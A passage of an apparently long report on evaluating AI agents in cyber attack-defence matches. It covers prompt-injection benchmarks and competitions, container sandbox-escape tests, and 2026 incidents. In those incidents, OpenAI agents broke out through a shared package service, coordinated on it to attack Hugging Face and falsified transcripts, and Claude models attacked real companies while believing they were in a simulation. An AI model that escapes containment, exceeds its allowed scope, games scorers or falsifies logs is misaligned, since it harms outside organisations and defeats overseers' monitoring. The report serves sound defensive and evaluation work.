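In the company network, the defender changed every password in the central user directory and blocked thousands of login attempts, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools and found a record of the defender's password changes, which included an administrator's new password. It used that password to copy all the credentials in the directory.

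According to the researchers, the defender still tripled the time to compromise, from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, and reduced the number of lost machines from 11 to six. But the 12 hours are the length of the session, and the attacker had copied the directory after about four and a half hours. The 11 machines come from the attacker's better result in two undefended sessions. The other session also ended with six machines lost, because several workstations had crashed. With only one defended session to compare, it is hard to tell how much the defender contributed.

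The military scenario went much better for the defender. Opus 4.6 used its head start to remove malware that was part of the scenario, repair a monitoring tool and add 17 firewall rules. The attacker's scans then set off 4,157 alerts. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and took another 16 minutes to block the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for a way around the block without taking over any machines.

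The defender probably saved a handful of machines, not 16. The attacker needed about 48 hours to take 16 machines without a defender present, while the defended session, in which it took none, lasted just under seven hours. The first two undefended sessions are a better comparison because they are closer in length. The attacker took three machines in the first, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, and eight in the second, which lasted 11 hours 24 minutes.

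The defender also faced a noisy attacker. Although the researchers had told the attacker to be stealthy, it scanned and guessed passwords so heavily that the alerts were hard to miss. The researchers acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well such defenders detect intruders.

### The smaller defender

Alias2-mini is small enough for customers to run on their own hardware. It captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, but it matched Opus 4.6 on flags as a defender there when it guarded every machine. It also defended the military scenario without losing a machine.

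The logs from the military scenario show a much weaker defense. Alias2-mini put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls, watched the internal network while the attack was happening at the edge, and never detected the attacker. The researchers attribute the outcome to strong passwords and login limits that were already part of the scenario. They may be right, but luck may also have played a part, since the attacker had taken three machines in a shorter session with no defender.

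In the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. It also removed a back door that Opus had left in place. But it changed no passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost the same result as with no defender. An evaluator who measured only time to detection would have ranked the two defenders in the wrong order.

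Six of the paper's nine authors list Alias Robotics as an affiliation, and the other three work at CYBER RANGES. CAI is an Alias Robotics product and, judging by its name, so is alias2-mini. The researchers conclude that small models on a customer's own hardware can be competent defenders, which would be good for Alias Robotics' business. Their evidence comes mainly from MHBench, where cutting off the servers counted as success, and from a military scenario in which the defender missed the attack. They note that they wrote the instructions for Opus 4.6 and never adapted them for the smaller model, so it may be capable of more.

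### Attack, investigation and repair as separate tasks

Detecting an intruder, working out what happened and fixing the flaw are different jobs, and a live match mixes them. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) presents a benchmark from the network company Cisco that scores them separately. It extends static challenges to defensive work, with 1,294 tasks and no live opponent. The leading scores below come from *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

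| Job | Tasks | How Cisco marks the result | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a CTF challenge | 850 | The exact flag or a completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 78.9% |
| Break into a running system | 229 | The exact flag or a completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 86.9% |
| Investigate an intrusion | 37 cases with 325 questions | An answer key | Claude Opus 5.5, 76.6% |
| Repair a real flaw | 178 | A language model compares the repair with the published security advisory | Claude Fable 5.1, 74.7% |

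No model led in every row, which supports testing the roles separately. It is harder to judge how far attack skill and defence skill diverge. Ten of the 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because the provider refused or does not serve such tasks, and those ten have seven of the eight best defence scores. The strongest defenders may also be strong attackers, but most of them have no attack results to check this against.

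Refusals also affect the scores of models that did take part. *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that models with attack skills refused to varying degrees when they faced the running systems.

The repair score deserves some caution as well, because a language model can approve a repair that only looks right. Cisco therefore also reports whether a known attack still works on the repaired code and whether the code passes the project's hidden tests. These checks are closer to what a match would measure.

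Even the best models correctly answered only 64.3% of the questions about finding threats in Windows logs. More expensive models were not reliably more skilled. The average cost per CTF task ranged from 6 cents to $3.84 across models, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, solved 63.4% of the tasks, more than the three most expensive models did.

### When the defender is the target

An agent that reads email, documents or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has written in them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A match can test for it by having one model write text that contains such instructions and another model process it.

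*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) has 21 scenarios with a fixed attacker and a fixed defender. Eleven involve indirect injection and six involve leaks of private data. In one, the defender scores suppliers for an audit, and the attacker wins if a particular supplier gets at least 70 points. In another, the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and the attacker wins if a reply contains a forbidden code. A program checks the result. The defenders have no real tools, so the test measures what they write and decide, not what they do to a live system.

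A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the first successful attack. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and the referee's feedback, but the defender starts every round with no memory of the previous ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles against all three, five times per scenario, which gives 945 battles.

| Defender | Attacker succeeded in round 1 | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
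|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(For a conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave 8.3 to 19.0% for the same number of battles, presumably under slightly different scoring.)

An attacker that learns nothing is still more likely to succeed at least once in 15 attempts than in one, so this jump alone does not show that the attackers learned anything. If Gemini had a constant 1.2% chance of failing in each round, it would fail at least once in 1 − 0.988^15, or about 17%, of battles, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

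A separate experiment is better evidence of learning. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave one attacker its full history and another no history, with 15 attempts each. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and the other won none. Memory clearly helped the attacker, at least on these three scenarios.

Memory helps the defender as well. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds, and 17 against one that remembered them. When the researchers adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation, the attacker won only eight. Denying the defender memory, as the main test does, is therefore rather harsh. It is realistic for a public chatbot, where anyone can start a new conversation, but less so for an agent that handles a long correspondence.

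The averages hide large differences between scenarios. In a larger rerun of a scenario where the defender had to protect a password, Opus failed in 30 of 60 battles despite its lower average, while GPT-5.4 failed in six and Gemini in three. When the attacker instead pretended to have authority over a paper's acceptance, Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

Defences can also help in some scenarios and not in others. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this reduced the attacker's wins from 110 of 270 to 70. Wins fell from 13 of 45 to none in the false-authority scenario but stayed at 18 in the password scenario.

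According to the researchers, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone. This mostly shows that three times as many battles produce more wins, not that the models found different kinds of weakness. The researchers count two inputs as different unless the scenario and wording match exactly. By that measure, every winning input was different, since the combined totals of 25, 30 and 53 equal the total number of wins against each defender.

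Cisco's security team also found that a test with one attempt can mislead. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes the team's test of 15 commercial models. Single-message attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 73% of the time. Amazon's Nova models had lower attack success rates in conversations than with single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in long conversations, at about 8%. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate from 88%. A ranking based on single messages would therefore have misplaced several models.

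### When a crash looks like a win

A defender can also fail because its server crashes or its software returns nothing, and careless scoring might count this as a win for the attacker. Jain and colleagues never count infrastructure failures as successful attacks. This rule mattered most in an open competition they ran in March and April 2026. Participants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending harnesses, which all had to use the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b.

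The final rounds produced 18,422 battles. The researchers removed 838 in which the defender's infrastructure had failed, and the attackers won 3,439 of the remaining 17,584, or 19.6%. The rate would have been 23.2% if the failures had counted as attacker wins and 18.7% if they had counted as successful defences.

Leaving out battles that end in a crash is probably the best simple rule, but it can bias the results. If an attacker can deliberately crash a defender, the rule hides a real weakness. A harness that tends to crash on difficult inputs would also have its hardest battles removed. The organisers should therefore publish the number of failures for each team and check whether particular attackers cause them.

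Even with the same model throughout, the attackers' success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending harnesses. The competition also gave the defenders harmless requests, because an agent could block every attack by refusing everything, but it would then be useless. These requests serve the same purpose as an availability check in a network match. The median team handled 96.6% of them properly on the first attempt.

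### Who stopped the attack

On the 30-machine MHBench network, the researchers credited a defender on one database server with protecting 33% of the flags. But the attacker missed the same 33% when there was no defender, because it didn't find the way to the databases in either match.

The same mistake is easy to make when the target is a language model, since a model often refuses an attack without help from the defence. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena meant to separate these cases. The arena has an attacker, a defence and a target, which is a chatbot given invented secrets such as account numbers. Because the secrets are known in advance, the judge can tell a real leak from a number the chatbot made up. The defence sits between the attacker and the chatbot, and can block or rewrite the attacker's messages and censor the chatbot's replies.

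When the defence blocks a message, the arena still sends it to the chatbot and scores the reply, but withholds that reply from the attacker. The attack's score depends on what the chatbot would have revealed, and the defence's score depends on how much of the reply's harm it kept from reaching the attacker. Without this step, a weak message and a dangerous one would look the same once blocked.

The arena also records how each round ended: the defence blocked the message, the defence changed the reply, the chatbot refused on its own, or the attack succeeded. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000, but only because the chatbot refused all 30 attacks by itself. The attributed defence rate, which counts only rounds in which the defence blocked or filtered something, was 0.000. A company that bought this defence because of its perfect defence rate and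 later switched to a more compliant chatbot would have had no protection.

Even the attributed rate can make a defence look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends ten messages, four of which would make the chatbot reveal a secret. The defence blocks three of those four, along with two messages that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that would have worked without the defence | 4 of 10 |
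| Rounds in which the attacker got nothing | 9 of 10 |
| Rounds in which the defence intervened | 5 of 10 |
| Dangerous attacks that the defence stopped | 3 of 4 |

The last row is the best measure of the defence, and ACEA's records contain the data needed to calculate it. A defence that blocks every message would score perfectly in the last three rows, so the evaluator also has to send harmless messages.

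The choice of target chatbot affected the results of the ACEA experiments more than anything else. With the same attacker and the same weak defence, the attack success rate was 0.000 against one chatbot and 0.700 against another. Shen and colleagues conclude that a test of a defence needs a fairly permissive target, because a strict one leaves no attacks for the defence to stop. Instructing the chatbot to be more permissive did not have the same effect as choosing a different model.

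The experiments were small, and most combinations had only one run of 30 rounds. When the researchers ran one combination three times, the success rates were 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200, so a rate of 0.000 from a single run means little. The platform also failed to record which model was the target, so the researchers had to work it out afterwards from server logs.

The method cannot show what a message would have done if the defence had not rewritten it, because the chatbot sees only the new version. An attacker that receives no reply might also have behaved differently if it had received one, so the measured strength may exceed the real danger.

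An evaluator could use the same idea in a cyber range by repeating each blocked attack on an undefended copy of the network. This would take more work than asking a chatbot for one extra reply, because the copy must match the original's state at the moment of the attack.

### Human attackers

An attacking model can only find attacks that it is able and willing to write. Jain and colleagues note that some models refuse to write attacks, and that humans can pursue strategies that models have learned to avoid. Two large public competitions have tested agents against human attackers.

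*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that collected 1.8 million attacks in one month on agents built from 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks made an agent violate its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. Participants could change one part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal it from the user in its final answer.

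Attackers broke every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, so they are not comparable with the rates over 15 rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Even a 0.5% rate means one success per 200 attempts, which is not much work for a patient attacker. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

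The attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which gave them an advantage over real attackers, who would have to discover or guess this. But each attack had to work in a single turn, with no chance to follow up.

In one competition, Zou and colleagues found minimal correlation between a model's robustness and its capability, its size or the computing power it used to answer. In the other, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between robustness and capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was highly capable but the easiest to break.

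Thirteen or 22 models is a small sample for a correlation, and participants chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names. Most of the 13 models ran with reasoning turned off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on, and Cisco's result for Grok suggests that this setting can matter a lot. Still, a 17-fold difference between two leading models of 2025 is hard to explain by general ability.

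However, models share some weaknesses. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that attacks that had broken a robust model were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. Jain and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they replayed winning attacks. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A fixed set of attacks developed against a weak model will therefore make a more robust one look safer than it is.

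This also matters for agents that guard networks, because they read logs and requests that an intruder has partly written. The intruder could try to hijack the agent instead of avoiding it. A good record in defending machines is weak evidence that an agent would resist hijacking, so an evaluator has to test for that separately.

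## Keeping the contest contained

All of these matches depend on a closed network, but in 2026 several test networks turned out not to be closed. Agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems while working on static challenges, which are easier to contain than matches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also reported an incident, and in October tests by Trajectory Labs reached Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

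### Why a match is harder to contain

Every connection in a contest is a possible way out of the test environment. A static challenge needs at most one, from the agent to its target. In an attack-defence match, the two sides must be able to reach each other, and the referee must reach both. Each agent also needs a link to its language model and may need to download software for its repairs.

Agents also have more power in a match. A defender needs administrator rights to repair its own machine, and a successful attacker may gain control of its opponent's. The containment therefore has to hold even when an agent fully controls the machine it works from.

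Evaluators who want to measure capability often switch off the safeguards, which leaves containment as the only protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in the tests that went wrong, and both say the safeguards on their public products would have caught the behaviour.

Monitoring is also harder during a match, because the organisers have asked for the network scans, password guessing and break-ins that would normally alarm a security team. An alarm that reacts to attacks will go off constantly, and the staff will learn to ignore it. The useful alarms react to traffic crossing the edge of the range.

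### The steps in order

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, draws a short protocol from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Evaluators should state the scope of the test, list the agents' tools, credentials and exits, test the exits before the run, keep records, and settle who can pause the run and who informs others. For a match, the work could look like this:

1. List everything an agent can reach, including services that fetch things on its behalf.
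2. Remove every route to the internet, and copy the software the agents need into the range beforehand.
3. Connect the contestants only through the services they are supposed to attack, and keep the referee's program and records out of their reach.
4. Before the run, try to get out from the position of an agent that fully controls its machine.
5. Watch the traffic at the edge of the range, and store the logs where no agent can change them.
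6. Give someone on duty the means and the authority to stop every agent at once, and test the stop.
7. Write down who will tell affected organisations if something gets out, and how quickly.

Unless the evaluators run the language model inside the range, the agents need an outside connection to reach it. The evaluators can route this connection through a gateway that forwards only requests to the model. The referee is also a risk, because it has to connect to machines that the agents control. It is safer if the referee opens these connections itself and accepts only short strings in a fixed format from the agents.

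### Testing a sandbox from inside

Testing whether a model can escape its sandbox is dangerous if the model succeeds. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* by placing one sandbox inside another. AISI and the University of Oxford released their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

The inner sandbox is a container, which separates a program from the rest of a computer but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. The outer sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The flag is in the virtual machine but outside the container, so an agent that submits it must have left the container. The virtual machine still separates the agent from the evaluators' real computer.

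The researchers planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container software or its settings, and six are in the kernel. The researchers told the agent that it was in a container and should get out, but not which weakness to look for. Each model had five attempts at each task.

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts, GPT-5.2 in 27% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper gives 49% in one place and 56% in another. The large models did well on tasks that a security professional could solve in under half an hour, many of which involved careless settings. At medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model solved a task at the two highest difficulty levels.

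These results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task. The jump to 100% is partly due to the scoring, which counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. The newer models also had 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the older ones. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so if it made the planned 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them. In all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the agent's own attacks.

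These rates show that a container with a common configuration mistake will not hold a leading model, and many of the attempts cost only about a dollar. They don't measure the chance that an agent escapes from a well-kept container, because every task had a weakness and there was no active monitoring. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it.

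The models also found four escape routes that the researchers had not planned, two of which used default login details left on the virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes. Even environments built specifically to test isolation had unplanned escape routes, which is a good reason to let an agent search for them before a contest begins.

SandboxEscapeBench does not test for escapes from the virtual machine itself or check whether the network is closed, and both matter for a match. It cannot test the network, which was the barrier that failed at OpenAI, because its containers have an internet connection.

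### How OpenAI's agents broke out

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given a known flaw in a program and must produce a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol also took part.

The agents worked in separate containers without direct internet access. To install software, they used an internal package service, which fetched files from outside for them. Many sandboxes shared this service, and until early July they also shared a login for it. The service therefore gave the agents a route to the internet and a way to reach one another, although they were supposed to be isolated.

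OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the package service, asking for a file it cannot find. Other agents soon leave notes too. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access. |
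| 27 June | An alert reports network scanning. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The service fails under the agents' traffic. Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, and they rebuild the service. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service. |
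| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the attack. It informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The repair in early July fixed the flaw that the agents had used, but the sandboxes could still reach the package service, and the service could still reach the internet. When the agents found another unknown flaw, they could get out again. On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. The network controls blocked it, so it went through the package service instead.

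Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Contest organisers can learn most from the decision of 27 June. The scanning looked like something a hacking test would produce, but the responders had also found the notes and the use of the package service to get further into the network. They needed a rule that any use of a system outside the test stops the run, whatever the explanation.

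### What the agents did together

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July runs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the package service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

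OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% used the board. But once an agent had made a discovery, the others could build on it. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet. The next morning it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, another agent posted instructions for repeating the attack, and hundreds joined in. A barrier between contestants therefore keeps a match fair and also prevents the most successful agent from determining how far all the others get.

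Containment matters particularly for mirror matches. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the sender and the reader were copies of the same or a similar model working on similar tasks. Two players could pass such messages through a shared cache or log, for example to trade flags, and the organisers might mistake the deal for a hard-fought draw.

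Material left over from earlier runs can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Rebuilding the range between matches therefore helps contain the agents as well as keep the comparison fair.

Many of the agents were working on tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one from the rest:

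(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the flaw that the agent is supposed to use, which was the only one its instructions allowed. An agent with a large budget, no permitted solution and no good way to give up had time to look for a forbidden solution.

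Even if every challenge is sound, an attacker may have no permitted way to win once the defender has repaired the flaw. Better defenders will put more attackers in this position. Organisers can reduce the pressure to break the rules by letting an agent declare that it is finished and by stopping long, fruitless runs.

OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In either case, the scoring gave the agents a reason to leave the sandbox, and keeping the scorer out of reach did not remove the incentive to look for it elsewhere.

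### Stopping the agents and keeping the records

The attack was already over when OpenAI blocked the evaluation. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, a week before OpenAI's block.

Finding every copy took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. A stop button is useful only if someone knows everything it has to stop, which is a lot to track in a league with 12 combinations of model and harness.

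OpenAI has since announced stricter rules. Automatic monitors will read the models' reasoning and actions and are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. High-risk code must run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. That design would have been much better in July, when a single shared service could undo the isolation of every container connected to it.

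OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement knowing what to look for. Even with an alert, the team might not have stopped the run, since OpenAI already had people looking at the problem on 27 June and again on 5 July.

Agents can also falsify the transcripts that monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they studied, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were small tests of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they describe different records. Organisers can avoid having to settle the question by recording traffic outside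 the machines the agents use.

The independent evidence covers only part of the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal starting date of 26 June but say that nearly all their data came from that week. They spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Their remit excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Their work therefore gives some outside support to the account of how the agents coordinated, but the explanation of why the containment failed comes mostly from OpenAI.

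### Connections that nobody had checked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents, involving six runs. A fourth came to light in August. In all four, a mistake in the set-up had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break a barrier to get online.

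All four incidents involved CTF challenges built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which both companies believed. The instructions did not say which systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into third-party systems | It had tried to abort the task but could not |
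| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

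In at least two of these incidents, the target did not work as intended. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company before it turned to the real one, and the research model could not reach its target at all. As at OpenAI, the agents kept looking for a solution when the permitted route was blocked. Anthropic has since added a test in which a faulty CTF task has no solution within its scope.

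Trying to open a few outside websites from the agent's machine before the run would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the access paths and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Organisers can avoid the confusion over company names by using web addresses reserved for testing, which never belong to a real business.

The wrong instructions made the incidents worse, but it is unclear by how much. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the set-up, since Claude had been told that everything it saw was simulated. Its later assessment was harsher, describing the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The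 research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of the replays. Keeping a match contained should therefore not depend on the agents noticing that they have left the range.

The same bias can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says that monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An alarm based on network traffic does not depend on what the agent believes, because any packet from the range that reaches a public address means the containment has failed.

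Anthropic stopped its tests much faster than OpenAI once it had found a problem. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it informed its partner and tried to contact the three organisations. By the time of its report three days later, it had still not reached one of them, and the other two had not noticed the intrusions. But the earliest incident dated from April, so most of the delay came before the review began. The public registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. A plan for informing others has to start with detecting the escape, because the victims may never notice it.

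### Access left open on purpose

Evaluators sometimes give agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and concerned 122 runs with live internet access. Anthropic says it also plans to examine the transcripts of those runs.

Before July, OpenAI also let some training runs use the web through a gateway that was supposed to enforce central rules. On 26 May, agents in these runs found six Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for further web requests. The permission to look things up had in practice also allowed the agents to log in to other people's accounts and publish material. OpenAI found no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

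Agents with internet access can harm someone without escaping the range. A sealed range can tolerate an agent that misunderstands the rules, but when the agents have internet access, the organisers depend on clear limits, a gateway that enforces them, and someone who watches the run. The gateway should allow only a short list of sites and block anything that sends data or uses a login. A match rarely needs even this limited access, because the organisers choose the services and can copy the necessary software and documentation into the range.

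### What a clean record proves

Most contests will probably end without a known escape. It is tempting to conclude that the range is secure, but a short run of clean results rules out very little. Suppose that every run has the same probability p of an escape and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

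(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean runs, the escape rate could still be as high as about 3%. If all 466 valid CyberArena matches were clean, the bound would be about 0.6%.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 matches without an escape. A match between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 costs $48 in model use, so 3,000 would cost about $144,000. Even then, a developer that launched 20,000 agents could expect up to 20 escapes. Spending some of that money on agents explicitly told to escape is far cheaper, since ordinary contestants may never try.

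The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. At OpenAI, agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board, and Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A hundred clean one-hour matches are therefore weak evidence about a contest that runs for days. A new model, a new harness or an update to a shared service also changes the conditions, so the count of clean matches should start again.

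Real runs are often not independent either. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents involved the same challenge, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents used discoveries that a few had made. If the danger lies mainly in the challenges, 100 runs on ten challenges are closer to ten trials than to 100, and the bound is closer to 26% than to 3%. (With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

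Anthropic's review shows that escapes can do damage even when they are rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, there is about a 65% chance that 10,000 runs would include no escapes. The rate was presumably much higher on the faulty challenges and close to zero where the network was closed, so the average is of little use for predicting escapes from a particular range.

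These calculations assume that every run without a reported escape was clean. If reviewers catch three out of four escapes, 100 apparently clean runs leave an upper bound of about 4% on the escape rate, and if they catch half, the bound is about 6%. Anthropic's first review found three of the four incidents now known. It relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incident of similar severity.

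## Measuring capability and safety separately

Evaluators can switch off a model's safeguards inside a closed range without endangering anyone outside it. Running the same matches with the safeguards off and then on shows how many successful attacks the safeguards prevent. Neither set of matches shows what the agent does without being asked, so evaluators also need to count out-of-scope actions.

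OpenAI divides the problem in much the same way. Its *Path to Astra* names two sources of severe cyber harm from GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

### Running each match twice

The evaluator runs each match twice, once with the attacker's safeguards off and once with them set as they are for customers. The challenge, harness, budget and opponent stay the same, and both runs start from a fresh copy of the range. The opponent's safeguards must not change either, because a defender that refuses to work makes the attacker look better. Luck affects any single run, so each challenge needs several pairs of runs.

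Switching off all of a model's safeguards is difficult. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and replies, so a developer can disable them. But the model learned its refusals in training, so it may still decline to attack even when the classifiers are off. Removing those refusals requires a differently trained version of the model, which may also differ slightly in skill.

Someone who wants to misuse a model will reword a refused request and try again. If the attacking agent in a run with safeguards on gets one plain instruction and gives up at the first refusal, the evaluator has measured only protection against casual misuse. The results should therefore state how hard the attacker tried to get around the safeguards.

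In an invented example, an older model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs with its safeguards off and in 2 of 100 with them on. A newer model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs with its safeguards off and in 5 of 100 with them on.

| Question | Figure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do without protection? | Success rate, safeguards off | 20% | 60% |
| What can someone achieve with the public product? | Success rate, safeguards on | 2% | 5% |
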